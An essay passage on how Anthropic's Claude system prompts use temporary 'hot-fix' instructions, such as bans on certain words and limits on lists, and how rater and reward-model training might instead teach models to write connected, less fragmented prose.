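Breunig (2025) uses the term "hot-fixes" for short instructions that a developer adds to prevent particular mistakes until it can correct the behaviour in training. He compared the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 prompts and found that the old hot-fixes were gone, including one on how to count letters. Claude 4 could count the Rs in "strawberry" without that instruction, though chatbots had often got this question wrong. Breunig concludes that training had almost certainly made the hot-fixes unnecessary.

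However, the removal of an instruction doesn't prove that the habit it targeted is gone for good. In February 2026 Anthropic told Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 not to use the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It left this rule out of the April prompt for Opus 4.7 and the June prompt for Fable 5, but restored it in September for Fable 5.1. Either the habit came back in the newer model or Anthropic had removed the rule too early.

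Restrictions on lists stayed in the system prompts much longer than a typical hot-fix, perhaps because the habit is hard to train away, especially if raters and reward models keep scoring lists higher. Anthropic may also have preferred to handle it in the prompt. Training a model to avoid lists would affect every developer who uses the API, including those who want lists, while a prompt can make the Claude app's answers plainer without changing other products.

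But training could change how the model explains things. Raters could compare two answers that give the same facts without Markdown, and choose the one that connects its points more clearly. A model trained on many such pairs would be more likely to write the connected answer about the houseplant than the fragmented one. Developers can request the same quality in a prompt, but that relies on the model already being able to write that way and recognising when it hasn't.

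The training signal would have to measure more than formatting symbols. The corrected reward model from Zhang and colleagues, for example, adjusts only for bold words and list items, so it wouldn't detect a paragraph of fragments. If raters also liked quick, confident points, the model could learn to give fragments higher quality scores.
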